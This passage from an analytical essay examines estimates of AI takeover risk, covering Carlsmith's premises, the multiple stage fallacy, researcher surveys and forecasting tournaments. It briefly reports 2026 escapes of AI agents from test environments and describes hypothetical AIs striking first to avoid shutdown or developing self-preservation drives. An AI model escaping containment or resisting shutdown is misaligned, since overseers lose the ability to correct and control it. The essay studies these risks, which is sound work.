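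Carlsmith regards premise 6 as largely a matter of ethics, on which a good forecasting record counts for less. Without that premise, the probability of disempowerment is 5.4% on his numbers and 0.5% on the forecasters', which is still a tenfold gap.

The superforecasters' six medians multiply to 0.2%, but their median overall probability was 1%. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, because the product of the medians need not equal the median of the products. Suppose three people estimate two steps. The first gives 80% and 10%, the second gives 10% and 80%, and the third gives 10% and 10%. Their overall probabilities are 8%, 8% and 1%, so the median is 8%. But the median for each step is 10%, and 10% of 10% is 1%. The product of the medians can also be the larger figure, as in 2022, when the superforecasters' medians multiplied to 0.9% and their median overall probability was 0.3%.

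Some individuals were also inconsistent. One superforecaster's six answers multiply to 0.4%, yet the same person put the overall probability at 15%. People who do this may have in mind a catastrophe that doesn't require all six premises, or may not have assumed the earlier premises were true when they estimated the later ones. The 1% is a better guide to the group's opinion than the 0.2%, which may not be anyone's view, because the 1% summarises answers to the question of interest.

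Good Judgment also asked, without dividing the question into steps, how likely loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AGI) is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2200 if AGI exists by 2070. The median was 6%. The group gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, so the unconditional probability of such a catastrophe is about 2.4%. This is compatible with 1% by 2070, because it allows another 130 years for a catastrophe to happen. But the same people thought APS systems twice as likely as AGI by 2070, which is harder to explain. Carlsmith notes that the two have different definitions, but he questions whether the differences justify so large a gap. Since the deadline, the technology and the number of steps all changed between the two questions, nobody can tell how much the steps alone lowered the answer. Figures of 0.2%, 1%, 2.4% and 6% could each be quoted from this one exercise.

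Carlsmith changed his view only a little after the review. He did not find the written arguments persuasive, he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions decades away, and he already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. (Some domain experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament similarly resisted the superforecasters' views.) He still counted the low estimates as evidence against his view, and he allowed that good forecasters may be better at weighing the considerations, a skill that their written arguments might not show.

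### The multiple stage fallacy

Critics of decomposition say that it can make almost anything look unlikely. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, called this *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His main example is an article in which the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to become the 2016 Republican nominee for president, all of which Trump got through. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages by his opinion of Trump at the time of writing, instead of the opinion he would have if Trump had already got through the earlier ones. Even people who know they should make this adjustment find it hard to change their minds enough about a hypothetical.

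A simple model shows how large this error can be. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI, and a catastrophe requires six steps. Each step has a 90% chance of happening in a careless world and a 10% chance in a careful one. Before any step has happened, each looks 50% likely, and multiplying the six probabilities gives 1.6%. The correct probability of catastrophe is 27%, because if the first step happens, the world is probably careless. That makes the second step 82% likely, and each later step is around 90% likely if the earlier ones have happened.

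People also hesitate to give any step a probability that high. The wiki entry *Multiple stage fallacy* gives an example from late March 2016, when prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75%. That implied something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. Without the markets to back it up, the 90% might have sounded overconfident.

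Soares applied the objection to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He argued that anyone trying to look reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%, which yields 1.6% with six steps and 12.5% with three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the format. Soares's own off-the-cuff estimates were 77% for a three-step version (85% × 95% × 95%) and 69% for the six-step version, and he thought both were too low.

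Those two figures suggest that the number of steps matters less than Soares feared. Doubling the number of steps lowered his estimate by eight points, but he and Carlsmith were more than 60 points apart on either version. Carlsmith's three-step version (65% × 35% × 20%) came to about 5%, like his six-step version. This match is weak evidence because he was used to thinking in six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

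Carlsmith had also restated the argument in terms of survival, in which humanity escapes if any one of the six premises is false. Soares replied that this version has the same bias, because there are still six ways to survive and only one way to reach catastrophe. He offered an argument in which survival is the outcome that requires several conditions. Humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out to be fairly easy, and a research culture that takes it seriously. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that humanity might well survive even if some of these conditions failed. For example, a careless research community could still solve an easy problem.

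His broader reply was that some events do require many things to happen. The chance that someone wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark should be tiny, and multiplying is the way to show it. The steps have to be chosen to match how the event would come about. For takeover, he thinks three steps is close to the minimum, because AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it. He acknowledges in his original report that 5% is a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, but he would add only a percentage point or two for that.

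Carlsmith conceded more to Soares on premises 4 and 5. Soares thinks few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so if premise 4 holds, premise 5 probably does too. Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he had been thinking of revising premise 5 to reflect this. He and the superforecasters also differ most on premise 5.

Participants in a workshop reported in *A model-based approach to AI existential risk* (2023) objected to premise 4 for a different reason: AI systems might take over quietly, through manipulation and economic pressure, without ever causing a trillion dollars of visible damage. They also noted that even if alignment is hard, some developers might manage it, and their aligned systems might help defend against misaligned ones. Estimates of premises 4 and 5 therefore have to average over very different scenarios, some with such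 defenders and some without.

Jeff Kaufman defends the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* He argues that working through the steps forces people to think about each one and helps against the planning fallacy, the habit of assuming that a project will go smoothly. He adds that businesses often estimate what share of people will become customers by multiplying the shares they expect to pass each stage, and that they do pretty well with this method. But a business can count how many people pass each stage and correct its estimates, which nobody can do for a takeover.

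### Chains that persuade too much

Psychologists have found the opposite error, in which people overestimate the probability that several things will all happen. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, quotes Daniel Kahneman's account of the studies. People start from the probability of a single step and don't adjust far enough down. Seven steps that are each 90% likely have only a 48% chance of all happening, but the story they make may feel much more probable. A detailed account of how AI takes over could persuade readers in this way, and assigning each step a probability and multiplying is a good remedy. Carlsmith had a similar worry about his own argument. It felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that visions of the future like this are generally wrong.

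Listing many separate routes to disaster can also inflate an estimate, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains. If ten independent routes to takeover each have a 5% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 40%. If the true chance of each is 1%, that probability is just under 10%. Overestimating each route by four percentage points, an error that would be hard to notice, therefore adds about 30 points to the total.

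One way to look for these biases is to ask the same people to estimate both the steps and the total. Bates did this in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* with 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. He adapted Carlsmith's premises, dropped the 2070 deadline and asked everyone to assume that AGI had arrived. The average answers to the six steps multiplied to 18.7%, while the average direct estimate was 23.2%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. The direct estimates were higher than the products, as with the superforecasters in 2023, but either bias could explain the gap. Multiplying could have pushed the products too low, or a compelling story could have pushed the direct estimates too high.

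### Uncertainty carried through the chain

So far each step has had a single number. To see how uncertainty about these numbers affects the result, Bates borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to estimate the chance that humans are alone in the universe. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplies the answers together. After 5,000 rounds, about half of the results were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. The geometric mean of all the results, which is the average of their logarithms turned back into a probability, was about 1.6%.

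So many results are low because one low probability pulls the product down, and no other step can raise it again, since no probability exceeds 100%. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% leaves the product at 1.3%. Bates concludes that the risk is more likely than not below 3%, though it could also be much higher than most people think.

Bates's headline figure of 1.6% is a poor estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30%, depending on facts that nobody knows yet. Among 2,000 such worlds, 1,000 of each kind, about 301 would end in catastrophe, so the probability to bet on is 15%. The geometric mean of the two risks is only 1.7%. A commenter on the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, questioned the step from the spread of possible risks to the geometric mean, and Bates himself allows that one could dispute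 whether 1.6% gives fair betting odds. When a simulation draws the probability of each step independently, the ordinary mean of the results is the product of the average answers, which here is 18.7%. Carrying the uncertainty through the chain shows how widely the possible risks vary, but gives no reason to lower the overall probability.

The independent draws create another problem, because they produce combinations of answers that no single person would give. One round might take one step from an optimist and the next from someone who expects the worst. *A model-based approach to AI existential risk* used a similar method on the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers, fitting a smooth curve to the spread of answers for each premise. Multiplying the reviewers' medians gives about 9%. With the spread included, half of the resulting distribution lies below 1% and a tenth lies above 15%. The reviewers'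 own totals were less concentrated at the low end, with four of the twelve below 1% and three above 15%. Twelve people are too few to prove much, but this difference is what one would expect if people who are pessimistic about one premise tend to be pessimistic about the others.

### Newer AI systems and the old premises

All of these estimates date from 2023 or earlier, and there seems to be no published revision that reassesses the premises in light of the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matched its claims to Carlsmith's premises, but it appeared before companies used AI agents for much of their research. Carlsmith has since conceded that his report said too little about what would motivate an AI system and about the trade-offs that a system not yet all-powerful would face in deciding whether to seek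 power. An AI system may not seek power if it expects to be caught or can get most of what it wants by cooperating, and none of the six premises addresses this calculation separately.

Recent progress bears most directly on the first two premises. AI agents can now plan and carry out long tasks, and companies spend heavily on them, so 65% for APS systems by 2070 looks too low, and 80% for strong incentives probably does too. But raising both to 100% would only about double Carlsmith's original 5%, and would take the superforecasters' product from 0.2% to 0.3%. Better scores on capability tests can't raise either estimate much further unless they also change someone's mind about the later premises.

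The 2026 escapes of AI agents from their test environments are more relevant to premises 3 and 4. They fell far short of a trillion dollars of damage, but they are the sort of early accident that Carlsmith hoped people would learn from. Soares predicted that civilisation would squander such warnings, as he thought it had with Covid-19. Carlsmith's counterexamples were the accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller than the pandemic but still changed how people treated nuclear power. How developers and governments respond to the 2026 incidents will be some of the first real evidence on this disagreement.

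## Surveys of AI researchers and safety specialists

The estimates of Carlsmith's premises came from small groups of people who were already interested in the subject or had agreed to study it. A survey can reach thousands of people, but each respondent may spend only seconds on a question about human extinction, so the result depends heavily on who replies and on the wording of the question.

### The AI Impacts survey

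In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, emailed a survey to people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. The invitation reached 18,459 addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) responded, making it the largest survey of AI researchers up to then. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) first reported the results. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a revised version under the same title in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025.

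Because 85% of the invited researchers didn't reply, the averages could be badly off. Respondents gave an average probability of 16.2% that AI will cause human extinction or something comparable. If those who didn't reply would have averaged 5%, the average for the whole field would be under 7%.

AI Impacts tried to prevent this kind of bias. It offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, after a pilot showed that payment substantially increased replies. The invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, although they linked to earlier surveys, from which recipients could have guessed the more specific questions. AI Impacts also looked up public information about 369 people who replied and 589 who did not. Industry researchers, women and highly cited authors were underrepresented among those who replied, but seniority made little difference to how likely people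 thought an extremely bad outcome was. Only about one respondent in ten had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so most were not campaigners on the subject. These checks are better than most surveys can offer, but they can't show whether worried people were more likely to reply, because the views of those who didn't reply are unknown.

### Three wordings of one question

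The team randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions about extinction. Half gave the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A quarter gave the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI systems will cause the same outcome. This question is the closest of the three to AI takeover. The remaining quarter answered the first question with a limit of 100 years.

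Almost all respondents also answered a separate question about "high-level machine intelligence", machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming that such machines will exist, they divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The survey gave human extinction as its example of an extremely bad outcome.

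| Outcome | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% | 38% |

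Losing control of AI systems is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment. A terrorist group could also use an obedient AI system to design a weapon. Anything that counts under the question about control therefore counts under the broad question as well, so

P(catastrophe through loss of control) ≤ P(catastrophe from AI advances)

The answers break this rule, because the question about control drew a median twice as high as the broad question and a mean 3.2 percentage points higher. No individual gave inconsistent answers, since nobody saw both wordings. But random assignment should have made the two groups alike, so the difference should come from either the wording or chance. Judging by the standard deviations that Grace and colleagues report, chance alone would produce a gap in the means this large less than 1% of the time. The survey's previous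 round, in 2022, had the same two medians, and its means were 15.7% and 20.5%, though with only about 150 people per question.

The doubled median exaggerates the problem. People answer in round numbers, and few choose anything between 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from one to the other as soon as half of the respondents give 10% or more. Just under half did so on the broad question and just over half on the question about control, so a difference of about four respondents in every hundred was enough to double the median.

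Mentioning loss of control may have brought a specific story to mind and made the outcome feel more likely, as in the studies that Kahneman describes. Some respondents may also have misread the question and estimated how likely extinction would be if humans could not control AI. The broad figure must be too low, the figure for loss of control too high, or both, and the survey doesn't show which. It is reasonable to say that the typical AI author in 2023 put the risk between 5% and 10%. A median of 10% in a later survey with different wording would not be evidence that researchers had become more worried.

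The discrepancy is larger for the question about long-run outcomes. Largely the same people gave an average probability of 9% to an extremely bad outcome and 14% to 19%, depending on the wording, to extinction or disempowerment. Some of them may not regard disempowerment as extremely bad, or may expect a catastrophe before machines can do every task. The response format probably matters too. People who have to divide 100% among five outcomes can see that a high number for extinction leaves less for the other four, which is not apparent when they fill in a single box. Grace and colleagues describe the answers as mostly consistent, which is fair for the medians but less so for the means.

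### Dates, trends and takeover

The way a question was framed changed the answers far more when the researchers asked for dates. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% point was 17 years for the first group and 34 years for the second.

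The choice between "tasks" and "occupations" made an even bigger difference. Respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but didn't give them an even chance of being able to do every occupation until 2116. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, and Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap of about 70 years. The people asked about occupations had first considered several specific jobs, such as surgeon, which may have made full automation seem harder. Depending on which question they use, readers could conclude from this survey that AI probably will or probably won't be powerful enough to take over by 2070, Carlsmith's deadline.

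Answers about risk have been much steadier than answers about dates. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the expected date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047. Over the same period, the mean answer to the broad extinction question went from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the mean for an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. One possible reason is that these questions have no deadline, so AI could arrive sooner without the total risk changing. Another is that many people write 5% when they mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about", in which case news would hardly change their answers. But a 2019 survey of a similar population by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues cite, found a median of 2%.

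Some of the respondents' forecasts of AI progress were far too slow, even though they were experts in AI research. They gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, but AI systems were solving famous open problems by 2026. A takeover would also depend on how companies, governments and armies behave, which AI researchers have no special training to predict.

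The survey contains little else about takeover. Respondents rated how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of 11 traits by 2043. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait with a median rating below an even chance. Respondents also rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserve over the next 30 years. The scenario closest to takeover, in which AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce people's role in decisions, ranked near the bottom. By comparison, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A scenario can be concerning because it is likely or because it would be terrible, so these ratings can't be converted into probabilities.

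### The 2026 survey of safety leaders

People who work on AI risk for a living give much higher estimates. In February 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed attendees of its Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in the field, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Their median probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and their mean was 34.1%. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Only about one in ten respondents to the AI Impacts survey put an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more, so the typical safety leader would have been among the most pessimistic tenth of AI authors, if the two questions are close enough to compare.

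The question put to the safety leaders doesn't mention AI, so a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that killed everyone would count. One respondent wrote that full extinction would be hard to bring about and that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war. Most of the others were presumably thinking mainly about AI, given what they work on, but 25% is not their estimate of the probability of AI takeover.

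Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One would not count a future in which humans no longer exist in their present form but humanity's considered preferences still have a major influence. Another counted only futures in which humanity has lost control and few or none of its values survive, which excludes deliberately handing power to a successor species that shares those values. A third put the probability of extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but thought such a future might not be bad. A fourth asked how much control most people have over their own time even today. Two of these respondents could both answer 25% and be predicting very different futures.

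Some of the 25% may also reflect the risk of humans using AI to seize power. When asked where people working on existential risk should direct more effort, 43 of the 59 respondents chose "more" or "much more" for AI-enabled takeover by humans, such as a permanent authoritarian state. They leaned very slightly towards less effort on takeover by misaligned AI. The question was about changes to current effort, so this doesn't mean they think misaligned AI is harmless. But they clearly had human dictatorship in mind, and some may have counted it as disempowerment, though it would not be an AI takeover by Bales's definition.

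Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive explains little of the spread in risk estimates. Respondents who expected artificial general intelligence sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so expected arrival dates account for about 6% of the variation.

### Who counts as a safety leader

After the organisers published the results online, commenters argued about the guest list. One critic thought that the guests came mostly from a single cluster of like-minded people, representing perhaps 30% of the thinking on AI safety. He objected to organisers inviting people who share certain ideas, giving them memos by prominent members of the same circle, polling them, and then reporting that leaders in the field agree. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading the memos, and that the guests' own votes had decided which memos became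 prominent. The organiser accepted that an event about existential risk selects for people who take it seriously, which the organisers had already acknowledged when they published the results.

Other commenters said different groups were missing. Researchers who expect advanced AI to be far off, or who work on its present harms, would rarely attend such a summit, and their absence probably raises the average. Another commenter wanted the sharpest critics from each school of thought, including MIRI and the campaigners for a pause, some of whom would probably have raised the average further. There is no official list of AI safety leaders from which to draw a random sample, so nobody can determine how much the invitations moved the median or be sure in which direction.

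Selection could produce a high median even if working on AI safety taught people nothing about the risk. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI researchers, 100 put the risk at 25% or more. A fifth of those 100 go into safety work, compared with 1% of the other 900. The safety field then has 29 people, 20 of them from the worried group. Without anyone changing their estimate after joining, more than two-thirds of the field puts the risk at 25% or more.

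### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Safety specialists might instead be more worried because they know more about the problem. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) looked for evidence of this in a survey of 111 AI experts, most of them academics. About 10% of the people he emailed took part. He measured how well participants knew four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. He does not report any estimates of P(doom).

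Field found two clusters of beliefs. People in one see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that misbehaves, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the other see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect it to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. This disagreement bears directly on estimates of takeover, because if future AI systems have no goals of their own, none will attempt a takeover and the estimates for every later step hardly matter.

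The experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. Only 21% of the experts knew the term "instrumental convergence" at least fairly well. It is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI systems off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it.

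His data only weakly support that explanation. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. The sample included fewer than a dozen safety researchers, and most of them came through a single Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the survey. Respondents could also be familiar with the idea without knowing the term. Most barely knew the term instrumental convergence, but 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation will emerge in advanced AI.

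Field also tested whether reading about the risks changes people's opinions, by giving each participant one of four short texts at random. Three warned about advanced technology, including one on AI alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to show that the texts had any effect. If ignorance were the main source of scepticism, a clear introduction to the argument should have increased people's concern at least a little. But five minutes of reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

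In the much larger AI Impacts survey, respondents who had thought more about AI risk also gave higher probabilities. The same doubt about cause and effect applies.

Field's results also show why asking experts whether they agree with a statement is a poor substitute for asking them for a probability. In his survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. Someone who thinks the risk is 2% and that newspapers make it sound like 50% could reasonably do so. A journalist could use the first figure alone to report that experts are alarmed, or the second to report that they are not.

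### The Delphi study

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Between rounds they see one another's anonymized answers and reasons, so they can change their minds without deferring to whoever is most senior. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The panel included staff of the UK and Korean AI safety institutes and risk managers from large companies, according to MIT's website about the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

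The experts considered 24 risks, and each rated only those in which they claimed expertise. For each risk, they distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. This is more informative than a single best guess, because an expert can say that the harm will probably be modest but could be enormous. They rated each risk twice, once assuming that governments and organisations add no further AI-specific safeguards, and once assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

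On average, the experts gave a 21.5% probability of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities by 2030 without further safeguards, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval measures how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how accurate the experts are. With pragmatic safeguards, the average fell to 12%. For AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, the category closest to takeover, the average was 9% with safeguards. This was eight percentage points lower than without them, implying a figure of about 17% without further safeguards.

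These percentages are higher than the AI authors' median of 5%, which had no deadline, but they refer to far less extreme events. Harm counted as catastrophic if it passed any one of ten thresholds, such as more than a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses or a "total surveillance state". A million deaths is less than 1% of the toll that counts as a global catastrophe in forecasting tournaments. $100 billion is a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise, which itself falls far short of disempowerment. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. AI-assisted cyberattacks that cost the world $100 billion would count as catastrophic in this study even if nobody died and every government remained in place.

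An AI takeover by 2030 would presumably also pass at least one of the thresholds, so the figures set an upper limit on the probability of takeover that the panel could consistently give. The limit is very loose because the dangerous capabilities category, which covers nearly the same abilities as TakeOverBench's list, counts harm from malicious people and accidents as well as from misaligned systems. Adding the categories together would make the limit even looser, because they overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone build a biological weapon could fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

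The panel's estimates also seem high. Even assuming pragmatic safeguards, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, including exposure to toxic content such as hate speech and pornography. Respondents may have felt they should assign some probability to every level of harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts have no record of accurate forecasting, that volunteers for such a study may be unusually worried, and that experts may be especially worried about their own specialities.

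Experts shared their reasoning over three rounds without settling the dispute between Field's two camps. Their comments on misalignment ranged from warnings that it could become catastrophic very quickly to claims that AI has no goals of its own and only reflects human values. Misalignment was among the risks on which the panel disagreed most, which Saeri and colleagues attributed to the lack of past cases. Some of the evidence has since changed. One worried expert predicted that by 2030 AI systems could complete engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours by themselves, while Todd's estimate for the best models of late 2026 was already 30 to 40 hours.

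### Estimates from named people

Public statements by well-known individuals get the most attention of all this evidence but deserve the least weight. Field mentions the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. An expert who thinks the risk is 4% seldom makes the news. A list of famous people's estimates depends on whom journalists quote and who is willing to name a number, so its average is not a meaningful measure of expert opinion.

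Survey respondents all answer the same question, whereas public figures such as Hubinger and Amodei have estimated different outcomes. Anonymous surveys also avoid the pressures of speaking publicly. Someone who resigns over a risk, or runs a company accused of creating it, has reasons to care how their estimate will sound and may find it embarrassing to change it later. Well-known experts also hear one another's estimates, so ten of them saying 10% may provide much less evidence than ten independent opinions would.

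Hinton's comment that nobody really knows how to estimate the risk sensibly applies to survey respondents too. But with guesses from thousands of people, rather than one, researchers can measure how much the guesses vary and how much they change with the wording of the question.

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 47% of the AI authors who answered the broad question gave a probability of 10% or more, so the size of Hubinger's "more than 10%" is not unusual. His estimate is striking because it is for everyone dying by 2036, whereas the AI authors were considering disempowerment as well as extinction, over a century or with no time limit.

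He may also know things that the AI authors did not, since he leads a safety team at a company with some of the most capable models. That would be a good reason to listen to him, but his percentage doesn't convey any of that knowledge. An account of what he has seen and why it worries him would be far more useful to someone forming their own estimate. A named person's estimate becomes more informative when they revise it, because the change can't come from surveying different people. Carlsmith's move from 5% to more than 10% is a rare case where the question also stayed the same.

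## Forecasting tournaments and standing panels

Most of the AI authors and safety leaders in those surveys answered quickly and alone, with no reward for being right. Organisers of forecasting tournaments and standing panels pay participants for accuracy or good explanations, have them write down their reasons, and have those who disagree argue with one another. Written reasons show whether a forecaster has understood the question, and arguing can expose a mistake or bring up a missing fact. Some organisers also ask the same people the same question again later, so that a change in the median reflects people changing their minds.

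Much of this kind of work on AI catastrophe comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Karger runs with Josh Rosenberg and Philip Tetlock.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. The organisers spent about six months writing definitions. Karger told 80,000 Hours that earlier writers on AI risk had meant anything from people being annoyed by AI to human extinction.

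The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organisers next formed mixed teams, and finally let participants read what other teams had written. Participants had to explain their forecasts throughout, and good explanations could win prizes.

It is hard to reward forecasters for accuracy on a question about the year 2100, because the answer won't be known for decades. For dates after 2030, FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and the people whose predictions of the others' forecasts were closest got the best scores. The hope is that someone who has thought hard about a question can predict what other careful people will conclude. But the method doesn't reward a person for knowing something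 important that everyone else has missed.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives the medians below. A catastrophe again means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction includes a fall in population to below 5,000.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
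| AI catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%, but it comes from only 29 people. For extinction by 2030, the experts' figure is 200 times the superforecasters', so the relative gap is smaller for the later date. Dividing each group's extinction figure for 2100 by its catastrophe figure gives the approximate probability that a catastrophe would lead to extinction, which is 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. The result is only approximate because the figures are medians. The groups therefore disagree mostly about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity, and much less about whether everyone else would then die too.

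The teams' written arguments were often about logistics. Sceptics pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, that an AI system would gain little by hunting them down, and that it might prefer to look for resources in space. Other participants listed ways it could be done, including engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and noted that AI systems might need to succeed only once. They added that an AI system could have motives other than hatred of people, and might strike first to avoid being shut down or cool the planet to suit its own machinery. The logistical objection is a good reason to doubt extinction but a much weaker reason to doubt takeover, because AI systems could rule the world and leave remote villages alone.

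Despite the low probabilities, both groups gave AI the largest share when FRI asked them how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks.

The people who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower probabilities of AI extinction than the rest. The median for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts. The latter group was only five people, which limits how far their skill could be a reason to trust the lower figures. Hadshar also notes that the superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may simply have known their friends' opinions.

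### Why so few minds changed

Four months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, despite payments for persuading others.

Some participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format. One, whose team was about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, often waited more than a week for feedback and by then had forgotten details of the question. Another had learned a lot from live conversations but doubted that a comment thread had ever had the same effect. A third suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. A commenter also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which left fewer people to make the experts' case. Many experts also arrived with settled views. About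 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which AI risk is a central concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer the psychological explanation that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, especially when no result will soon show whether they were right. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried other people were. The overestimate suggests that these participants spent much of their time among people who agreed with them. The difference between near and distant forecasts is weaker evidence, since anyone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it is far more capable would make the same forecasts.

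The near-term questions could not settle the disagreement either, because the most and least worried participants largely agreed about the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

### Eleven against eleven

In April and May 2023, FRI tried again with fewer people and much more supervision. It used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must show that they can describe each other's views fairly and then agree on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues explain in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that they wanted to test an objection from Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. That post suggested that many XPT participants had hardly encountered the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, and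 that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other topics, was too little to absorb them.

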